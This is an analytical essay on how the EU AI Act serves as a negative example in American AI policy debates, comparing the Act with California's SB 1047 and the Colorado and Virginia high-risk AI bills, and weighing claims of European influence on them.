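# The EU AI Act as a Warning in American and British AI Debates

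## The EU AI Act and how a foreign law becomes a warning

The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. It imposes stricter duties on systems with riskier uses and, among the largest models, on the more capable ones. Neither the United States Congress nor the British Parliament has passed anything like it, but politicians, lobbyists and think tanks in both countries discuss it frequently, often as an example of what to avoid. A foreign law or policy cited in this way is a negative exemplar. The comparison's value depends on how accurately the speaker describes the Act, so this section first explains what the Act contains.

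### What the Act contains

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans some practices outright. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases.

The Act allows high-risk systems but attaches heavy duties to them. Some of these systems are for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as the software in a surgical robot. The European Commission groups the duties under data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A company that makes CV-sorting software would have to check the quality of its training data, keep a technical file, run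 risk-management and quality-management systems, and put the product through a conformity assessment (a formal check that it meets the rules) before selling it.

Below that level, the Act imposes far fewer duties. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark. The Act adds almost no duties for other systems, such as spam filters.

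A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, the reporter Paige Gross (2025) cites Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who says the drafters began with specific uses of AI, then reworked their draft after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to add rules on large language models.

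The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations). Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, but developers can estimate it before training ends, without waiting to test the finished model. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and can change the threshold as the technology changes. Providers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among those risks chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the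 AI. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show that they comply.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For providers of general-purpose models, it is €15 million or 3%, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal, which might hurt a large American developer more than the fine.

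The Act therefore contains at least two different kinds of law. A state bill on discrimination by hiring software corresponds to the high-risk rules. A safety proposal, meaning a bill to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, corresponds to the few articles on systemic risk. Someone who says a bill follows "the EU approach" could mean either, and the costs are very different because thousands of ordinary businesses use hiring software, while only a handful of companies train models above 10^25 FLOP.

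### What applies in December 2026

The EU has changed the Act's original staggered timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a text in May 2026. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

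| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
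| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules on high-risk systems, which reach the most businesses, have not yet bound anyone. Any effect they have had on European companies must therefore come from the cost of preparing for them or from investors' expectations. Those costs may be real, since legislators conceded in the preamble to the omnibus that the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected", and gave this as a reason for delaying the rules.

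Enforcement is also new. The European Commission (2026) describes its first tool as "technical compliance dialogues" with the developers of the most advanced models, with fines and recalls if these fail. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for supervision a year after the deadline for choosing authorities.

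Europeans interpret the omnibus differently. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* called the proposal a deregulatory push that served large technology firms, and reported that over 120 civil society groups had written to the Commission in protest. The Future of Privacy Forum described the final text as a targeted change that left the core obligations alone. The final text fits the second reading better. It moved dates, softened a duty to train staff in AI and shifted machinery into a separate law, but it also added a ban, gave the Commission's AI Office more power and left the duties for the most capable models unchanged.

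Critics abroad, including Americans with no European connections, can nonetheless quote plenty of European criticism of the Act. In *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, the Italian administrative law professor Nicoletta Rangone collected complaints that the EU regulates because it lacks the money to invest, that the Act's categories predate generative AI, and that its layers of guidelines and codes undermine the legal certainty they are meant to provide. She added that rewriting the law months before it applied made the uncertainty worse.

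### The Brussels effect and its reverse

Political scientists call the spread of laws between governments policy diffusion. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how antismoking rules spread among American cities and distinguished four ways this happens. A government may learn from another's results, compete with it for business, imitate it to resemble it, or act under pressure from a higher level of government or from outside.

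The best-known account of how European rules spread abroad is the Brussels effect, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced in 2012. A company that wants to sell to the EU's several hundred million consumers has to meet the EU's strict rules. If maintaining two versions of its product costs more than maintaining one, the company applies the European rule everywhere, and people outside Europe become subject to a rule their own legislatures never voted on. Companies that already bear the cost may then ask their home government for the same rule, so that domestic rivals bear it too. The usual example of the Brussels effect is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018.

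With AI the effect is probably uneven. A developer can easily show a chatbot notice only to European users, but is much less likely to train a second frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, just for Europe. Testing done to satisfy EU rules may well therefore benefit everyone. Other governments had done little to copy the Act by May 2025. Gross counted Canada, Brazil and Peru as working on similar laws, while Britain, Japan, Australia and several others had chosen a lighter approach.

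A foreign law can also shape debate by giving people an example to reject. Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of comparative constitutional law, made this argument about constitutions in 2003. She observed that the people who write them often have a clearer idea of what they reject than of what they want, and she called the rejected examples "aversive" models. West Germany's 1949 constitution is a familiar case. Its drafters had watched the Weimar Republic's governments fall one after another, so they let parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time. An aversive model influences the new text in the ordinary sense, since the text would be different without it.

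Those German drafters had lived under the system they were rejecting. Most American legislators know European AI law at second hand, so their idea of it can differ greatly from the law itself. An earlier example is the American debate of 2009 over President Obama's health care reform. Opponents regularly held up Britain's National Health Service as a warning, although the bills in Congress kept private insurance and private hospitals. An editorial in *Investor's Business Daily* claimed that the physicist Stephen Hawking would have stood no chance in Britain. Hawking, who was British and lived in Cambridge, replied that he owed his life to the health service.

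The reform passed in 2010 anyway, though the comparison may still have had an effect. Congress dropped a government-run insurance option before passing the bill, and fear of a "European" system may have contributed to that decision. The case shows that how often people repeat a warning is a poor measure of what it achieves.

### Three uses of the warning

In the AI debates the warning comes in three forms, which call for different evidence and are easy to run together.

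One charge is that a bill copies Europe. Anyone can check this by comparing the bill with the Act and finding out who drafted it. Even if the charge is true, the copied rule can still be a good one. The charge persuades people who already dislike the Act, or who dislike copying foreign laws in general. Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant, told Gross that lawmakers of both parties say they do not want another country's laws determining American rules.

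Another claim is "Europe's economy shows where regulation leads". In Shipan and Volden's terms, this is learning from a bad result. It needs evidence that regulation, rather than scarce capital or a fragmented market, caused Europe's weakness in technology, and that evidence is contested. It also needs a reason to think the bill under discussion would work the same way as the European rules.

The remaining form of the warning, "Europe is imposing its rules on us", is a complaint about coercion, and it has a basis in the law. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Defeating or repealing state AI laws would not change what an American company selling in Europe must do, so this form of the warning supports trade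 pressure on Brussels more than votes against domestic bills.

The claims about copying and imposition also conflict. If European rules already govern how American developers test their models, a domestic bill with the same requirements would add little to their costs. Such a bill would be a heavy new burden only if the Brussels effect were weaker than the complaint about imposition assumes. Speakers often make both claims together anyway. At a congressional hearing on 21 May 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified that American innovators risked being squeezed between the Brussels effect and a "Sacramento Effect" of state rules. He also warned that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it adopted policies like Europe's.

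These arguments predate the law. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, wrote an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington just after the bill passed a vote in the European Parliament, most likely in mid-2023. He called Europe's technology economy "a cautionary tale", offering as proof that none of the world's top twenty technology companies came from the EU, and warned Congress against emulating the forthcoming rules. He also feared that the Act would set a global standard as the GDPR had done, which is an early version of the complaint about imposition.

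His evidence could not have been about the AI Act, which did not yet have legal force or a final text. At most it concerned earlier European laws and European business conditions generally. He also wrote that the bill would burden "even the most harmless AI applications", which seems inconsistent with a law whose requirements depend on the level of risk. Two years later, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the Act contributed to Europe's lag as part of a longer habit of strict digital regulation, but told Gross that it had not been in effect long enough to make much difference itself.

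Kovacevich was answering people who admired the European bill. He complained that Senator Amy Klobuchar had described the EU as "leading" on technology regulation and that the advocacy group Accountable Tech had called it an inspiration. Some American legislators did take the Act as a model for consumer protection, and Colorado's 2024 law, like the Act, built its duties around high-risk systems. At the 2025 hearing, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that Americans would be wise to study Europe's approach to protecting consumers online. Such praise is the easiest evidence for opponents to cite when they call a bill European.

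Even a critic of regulation, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, held Europe up as the example to follow on one point. He told the same hearing that the EU had passed its law to prevent what was happening in the United States, a "patchwork" of differing state rules.

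## California's SB 1047 and the charge of European influence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at preventing severe harm from the most capable AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it the following February. The Assembly passed it on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Some of its opponents called it a European import, a charge that can be tested by comparing the bill with the AI Act and looking at who helped draft it.

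### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) came under the same rules if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. Wiener said in July 2024 that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so at first the bill would have applied only to future models.

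SB 1047 targeted "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

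Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to undergo a yearly outside audit, submit a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

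The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but could seek the main fines only if it had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### Side by side with the AI Act

The closest part of the AI Act is its short set of rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| | SB 1047, final text | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing cost | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others |
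| Licence | None | None, but the provider must notify the Commission |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | No equivalent duty; the Commission can order a model off the market |
| Testing | For critical harms, before any release | For systemic risks, including adversarial testing |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | The Act itself requires none |
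| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, 30% for a repeat | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Damages | Attorney General could seek them, including punitive damages | None under the Act |

*California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in Communications of the ACM, also compares the two laws. It says the AI Act "does not focus on model size", which is true of the high-risk rules, where the duties depend on what a system is for, but overlooks the 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51, a size test set at a tenth of California's. The column also describes the Californian threshold as computing power or cost, but a model had to exceed the limits on both.

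The column is right that the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to install a "kill switch". Article 14, however, requires makers of high-risk systems to give the people overseeing those systems a "stop" button or a similar way to halt them. The column says both laws require independent audits, but the Act requires outside assessment of certain high-risk systems, not yearly audits of the largest models. The column also says the Act ignores fine-tuning, but the Act's preamble briefly addresses it, limiting the duties of a company that modifies someone else's model to the modification.

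Neither SB 1047 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to get permission to train or release a model. The Act's closest equivalent to pre-approval is the conformity assessment that high-risk systems need before sale. Wiener (2024) noted in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that he had decided against licensing as too invasive, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended it to the US Senate a year earlier.

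The European law usually allows much larger fines than SB 1047 would have. A developer that spent $100 million on computing power would have faced a fine of at most $10 million for a first violation in California. If its worldwide turnover were $10 billion, its maximum fine in Europe would be $300 million. The California bill also provided for damages, which might have narrowed that gap after a catastrophe.

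The Act and the bill also differ in the harms they cover. *A big win for the EU?* quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as saying that the Act's idea of systemic risk "captures more stuff", including structural discrimination. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the Act, thought California's rules on large models were more detailed and called the bill a good update of the EU's 2023 approach.

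A coalition that included the R Street Institute and the trade association NetChoice told Newsom in a letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, that some of the bill's mandates went further than the AI Act. This was true of the audits and the shutdown duty, so those provisions cannot have come from the Act. Yet the same letter warned California not to follow Europe's "tech-skeptical lead".

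The bill drew mostly on American sources. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) traces its computing thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Wiener described the safety tests as ones that the large developers had already promised the White House they would run. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, by Hosuk Lee-Makiyama and Claudia Lozano of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, does claim that the bill took its inspiration from the Act, but it offers little support beyond a suggestion that the European law put "some form of peer pressure" on Californian legislators. It also calls the bill much narrower than the Act and says the two had distinctly different aims, which makes the claim harder to sustain.

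### What opponents argued

European influence was one of the less common complaints about the bill. The most common was that it would drive AI development out of California. Google warned legislators that the state would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Meta said the bill would deter innovation. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, a San Francisco startup incubator, that made similar predictions. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its head office to Texas. He may have intended this, but the final text defines a developer without mentioning any connection to the state.

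Another major objection was the bill's effect on open models, which developers publish for others to download and modify. Y Combinator said the shutdown duty could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", as ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported. In a letter published by the trade group CCIA (2024), a business coalition compared the bill to holding an engine manufacturer responsible for any dangerous car someone later built around the engine. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, expected developers to stop publishing their models.

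Amendments addressed part of this worry. In the final bill, the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and the developer owed reasonable care, a much weaker standard than automatic liability. But a company that published a model could still have been held responsible for some modified copies, so the worry was fair.

Other critics thought the science was too immature. Lofgren (2024) wrote that the bill relied on tests and standards that did not yet exist, and neglected "demonstrable" risks such as discrimination and misinformation in favour of hypothetical ones. House Science Committee Democrats told the Speaker of the Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Meta complained about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" in a letter reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying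 to regulate AI*. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) dismissed the harms as "entirely theoretical". Wiener answered that experts already thought models were close to helping people make biological weapons, and that legislators who waited for settled standards would never legislate.

OpenAI (2024) mostly objected to SB 1047 because it was a state law. It wanted Congress and federal agencies to handle weapons risks and feared a patchwork of state laws, though it was content for states to legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. This claim concerned a perjury provision that the legislature removed in August.

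Neither OpenAI nor Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), mentioned the EU or the AI Act. a16z was one of the bill's strongest opponents. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) criticized the bill at length for its threshold, its liability rules and its effect on startups. He proposed regulating "specific high-risk applications" and malicious users instead. The first proposal is quite close to how most of the AI Act works.

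The firm did bring up Europe about six weeks later, in a fourteen-page letter to Wiener (a16z, 2024). The letter made seven main complaints, and one paragraph under the fourth noted that Apple and Meta had recently held AI products back from the EU because of its regulations. Lofgren also used the Meta example, in a single sentence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both companies announced their decisions before the AI Act entered into force, and the headline that a16z cited about Apple blamed the EU's "big tech law", the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law. European digital rules as a whole may well delay products, but those delays are a poor guide to the effects of a bill on safety testing.

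Trade associations and think tanks made more of the comparison. In AFP's *California looks to Europe to rein in AI*, published in March 2024, NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, described the "European approach" as "we must ban the technology". The AI Act bans a handful of practices and permits the rest, and in the same article Adobe's general counsel said his company felt good about how the Act had turned out. Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* made the more careful argument that a Californian law can become national policy without a vote in Congress. This applies the logic of the Brussels effect within the United States, and it doesn't depend on the AI Act having influenced California's legislators.

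### Newsom's veto

Newsom's (2024) *SB 1047 Veto Message* did not mention Europe either. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

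In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom disagreed with opponents of the bill who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no business regulating risks to national security. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted," but that they should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law the following year.

Newsom preferred to regulate AI systems according to where they are used and what they decide, an approach closer to the AI Act's high-risk tier than anything in SB 1047. Midha, Lofgren and OpenAI had also leaned toward rules on particular uses or on present harms such as discrimination. None of them asked for the Act's technical files and conformity assessments, so they cannot fairly be said to have wanted European law. But a broad California statute based on their advice would have reached far more businesses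 than SB 1047 and resembled the AI Act much more closely.

Newsom's veto message offers little evidence that the European comparison killed the bill. A veto message contains only the reasons a governor chooses to publish, and the R Street coalition had warned Newsom about Europe directly. But he had also heard from Lofgren's colleagues in Congress, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and several of the state's largest AI companies, and their stated objections match his far better than the coalition's warning does.

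### The EU's envoy in Sacramento

European officials did have contact with California's legislators. In 2022 the EU opened an office in San Francisco, in a corner of the Irish consulate, according to the Daily Journal's *Meet Gerard de Graaf, the EU's man in California* (2024). De Graaf, the EU's senior envoy for digital, led the office. His job was to promote EU technology policy and maintain relations with companies and politicians.

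He did much of this openly. In February 2024 he told a committee of the California Assembly that his colleagues in Brussels were following the state's AI bills "very closely". In April he went to Sacramento to see several legislators, including Wiener. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, counted at least six such trips by EU officials within two months. De Graaf then told Miller (2024), for *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, that he was advising legislators on three bills, including SB 1047. A summary of *Brussels boots on the ground in San Francisco*, an episode of Euractiv's podcast The Tech Brief, called the European Commission's work with California's legislators "direct" and "intensive".

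De Graaf also said that the three bills together would cover 70 to 80% of what the AI Act covers. This figure is weak evidence that SB 1047 itself copied Europe, because the other two bills probably account for most of the overlap. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill dealt with discrimination by automated decision systems, which the Act's high-risk rules also cover. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's bill required watermarks on AI-generated images and video. The figure was also a rough estimate from an official whose job was to promote alignment with Europe.

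The definition of AI in SB 1047 is the only documented link between the EU and the bill's wording. De Graaf said that his office had worked on a definition with Bauer-Kahan and with Senator Tom Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, because laws that start from different definitions are almost impossible to harmonise later. Umberg confirmed that his committee's lawyers had met EU officials many times, and said that federal agencies and the OECD had also informed the definition. SB 1047 adopted this shared definition, which, like the AI Act's, covers machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs.

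Wiener himself drew attention to the bill's connection with the EU. Y Combinator had claimed that courts might apply the bill to ordinary software, such as a search algorithm. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that the bill's definition of AI resembled the one in Biden's executive order, and that both houses had agreed on it "in close consultation with officials from the European Union". He meant this as reassurance, since companies generally prefer one definition to several. A month later, a16z wrote that Wiener had conceded that SB 1047 followed the AI Act "in significant ways, such as in its ambiguous definition of AI".

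The definition of AI was the only example the firm gave, and it made little practical difference. Any sensible definition would cover every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so the bill's thresholds determined which companies would have to comply. Neither Miller nor CalMatters traced any other clause to de Graaf's advice. European officials lobbied for alignment with the Act, but their influence on SB 1047 appears to have been limited to the shared definition.

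Some Europeans would still have welcomed the law. Zenner told Davies that it would be "a big win for the EU" and would help align rules around the world. Such remarks, though harmless in Brussels, were very useful to the bill's opponents in America.

### From contact to interference

After the legislature passed the bill, R Street Institute's *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores* portrayed these contacts as more sinister, describing the San Francisco office as a base from which the EU harassed American companies. It discussed SB 1047 alongside a letter about harmful content that Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, had sent to Elon Musk before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The article said Wiener had "warmly welcomed" the EU office to the city and "then went on to sponsor" a bill with "EU-style bureaucratic controls".

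This argument infers European influence from the order of events. One would expect a state senator who represents San Francisco to welcome a new consular office there, and Breton's letter concerned European rules on online content, not the testing of AI models. The article left out the better evidence, which was de Graaf's advice on the bill and the shared definition. It ended by calling on Congress to override both Brussels and Sacramento, and by saying that foreign countries did not need "tech embassies" in American cities. The EU Office in San Francisco was still holding events in January 2026.

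Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took the accusation to the US Attorney General, Merrick Garland. On 21 November 2024, two months after the veto, Cruz (2024) wrote to Garland that European governments had "moved to regulate within the United States". His letter, which did not mention SB 1047, gave the example of a conference in San Francisco that week on safety frameworks for frontier models. The British government's AI Safety Institute hosted the conference with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that researches AI policy.

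Cruz argued that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose that work. He noted that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum, and sent staff to lobby in Washington. He also noted that its leaders lived in Britain, that its American branch used a "virtual office", and that it collaborated on research with the AI Safety Institute.

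Part of this has some legal basis. FARA's definition of a foreign principal includes foreign organisations as well as governments, and Cruz cited Justice Department advice that political activity removes the exemption for academic work. The suggestion that a government was behind it is weaker. Registration depends on someone acting at a foreign principal's request, under its control or largely with its money, and a joint conference and some shared research fall well short of showing that the British government directed the Centre. FARA also exempts accredited diplomats, which may be why the letter's legal complaint was against a nonprofit while its political complaint was about governments.

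The letter was also imprecise about Europe. Cruz called the AI Safety Institute Britain's "AI regulator", but it was a research body that could not make rules, and Britain had left the EU four years before the AI Act became law. He listed the Act, the British institute, an international treaty and Biden's executive order as parts of one effort to control AI and, through it, speech. He wrote that people who worry about AI "safety" define it as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment, but the conference was about severe risks from frontier models.

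The breadth of the AI Act helped its critics here. In his letter, Cruz showed what Europeans meant by risk by quoting a passage from the Act on harm to "democratic processes" and on "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". SB 1047 contained nothing similar. A reader who knew about AI safety only from this letter could easily conclude that testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons and removing posts from X were the same policy. The accompanying Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, added that copying Europe would hurt Texas's technology industry, although the letter does not discuss Texas.

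The Centre, usually called GovAI, told Reuters that it knew of the request and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. "GovAI is a strictly independent organisation," its spokesperson said in the report, which Business Day carried as *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*. Cruz had asked the Justice Department to hand over its records on the Centre by 12 December 2024, a few weeks before Garland left office. In February 2025 the new Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a prosecution over conferences and policy comments much less likely.

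## State bills on high-risk AI: Colorado, Virginia and Texas

In May 2024, while California's legislators were still amending SB 1047, Colorado passed an AI law that did draw on the AI Act. Legislators in about ten other states, including Virginia and Texas, introduced or prepared similar bills over the following winter. The bills covered companies that use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and aimed mainly to prevent discrimination.

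### What Colorado's law shared with the AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about a person. It defined "substantial factor" broadly, as an AI output that assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The law covered decisions about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and legal and government services, many of which are also on the AI Act's high-risk list.

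Like the Act, it divided duties between developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination and give deployers documentation about training data and known risks. Deployers needed a risk-management programme and, according to HR Dive, an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification. They also had to tell people about the AI and let them appeal.

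The main difference between Colorado's law and the EU AI Act is the type of law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains that the Act is built on Europe's product-safety regime, which is why it requires conformity assessments. Colorado's law required no such certification and, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* pointed out, banned no uses. But it went further than the Act on impact assessments, requiring them from most deployers except small businesses. The Act requires them mainly from public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and some insurers.

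In 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a much lighter one, SB 26-189.

| | AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Colorado's SB 24-205 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main concern | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Discrimination | Notice, correction and human review |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment | None | None |
| Impact assessment | Some deployers | Most deployers | None |
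| Duty of reasonable care | None | Developers and deployers | None |
| Enforcement | National authorities | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Start | 2 December 2027 | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

### Ball's argument that the states were importing EU law

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, made the fullest case against these bills in *The EU AI Act is coming to America*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025. He called it "a fact" that the bills imported major parts of the AI Act.

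His best evidence of borrowing from the AI Act is the wording. The Act lists four kinds of system that can avoid high-risk status even in a sensitive area, such as one that performs "a narrow procedural task" or improves on work a person has already finished. Virginia's bill, HB 2094, had the same four in the same order and in nearly the same words, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Colorado's law had two of them.

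But the passage that the bills copied most closely is an exemption, which makes a law less strict. The AI Act exempts software that looks for patterns in past decisions only if it isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. The Virginia text that Ball quotes leaves out this condition, so its exemption is broader.

The European and Virginian impact assessments are more alike in purpose than in wording. Both cover how the deployer will use the system and what might go wrong, but the European one includes harm to any group of people, while Virginia's concentrates on discrimination. The idea also had American precedents, since Democrats in Congress proposed impact assessments for automated decisions in 2019, two years before the Commission published its first draft of the AI Act.

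Ball traced the borrowing to privacy law. After the GDPR, several states passed privacy laws that required risk assessments, and a profession grew up to write the assessments. In his account, the academics, activists, lobbyists and consultants who had worked on privacy then turned to algorithmic discrimination. They expected the EU to pass a comprehensive law and the states to follow with narrower laws with the same structure.

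Ball thought the immediate cause was the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington nonprofit that most of the large technology companies help fund. It ran a working group on AI for state legislators, and nearly everyone on the group's steering committee had introduced one of these bills. The Forum denied any involvement in the bills. Ball conceded that nobody could say who had led the effort, and he did not claim that the Forum's funders supported the bills.

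Other sources confirm much of this. Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces Colorado's law to the same group, which had about 30 members from both parties. Miller reported that EU officials gave the group several presentations. This is much stronger evidence of European influence than the documented link for SB 1047, which was a shared definition.

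The Colorado bill also had an American source. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". When the newspaper asked Workday, which sells personnel software, the company said it had engaged with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. The Colorado bill's sponsor, however, said that Connecticut's bill had influenced his. Scherer complained that the law was too kind to business, with weak enforcement and a wide exemption for small firms.

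### What compliance would cost

Ball's economic argument starts with how many businesses the bills might cover. An employer who asks ChatGPT to filter CVs still makes the final choice, but the filter determines which candidates the employer considers. The bills might also cover a social media platform that decides who sees a job advertisement. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software covered only tools that more or less made the decision, and companies could avoid it by having someone glance at the result. Advocates therefore wanted a broader test, but Ball thought this test left ordinary businesses unable to tell whether the law applied to them.

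He based the cost on an estimate for the AI Act by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, which he gave as 5 to 15% of a company's spending on AI in the normal case and 17% at most. He added that general-purpose chatbots, which came after the estimate, could raise the figure. American litigation could also raise it, since most of the bills made companies liable for negligence, while the EU had just dropped its plan for AI liability.

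I would not put much weight on these percentages.

The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, and its authors later explained that it was an upper limit for high-risk systems at companies with no quality-management system. The Commission's impact assessment that year also used a range of 5 to 15%, but as an estimate of the share of AI systems that would be high-risk, so Ball may have confused the two figures. Colorado required neither a quality-management system nor a conformity assessment, which account for much of the European cost.

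Ball also doubted that the benefits would justify the expense. He wrote that civil rights and consumer law already applied to discriminatory decisions, and that companies often caught biased software in testing. Peter Salib, the Houston law professor, likewise told Gross it was not clear that discrimination by algorithms needed a special AI law.

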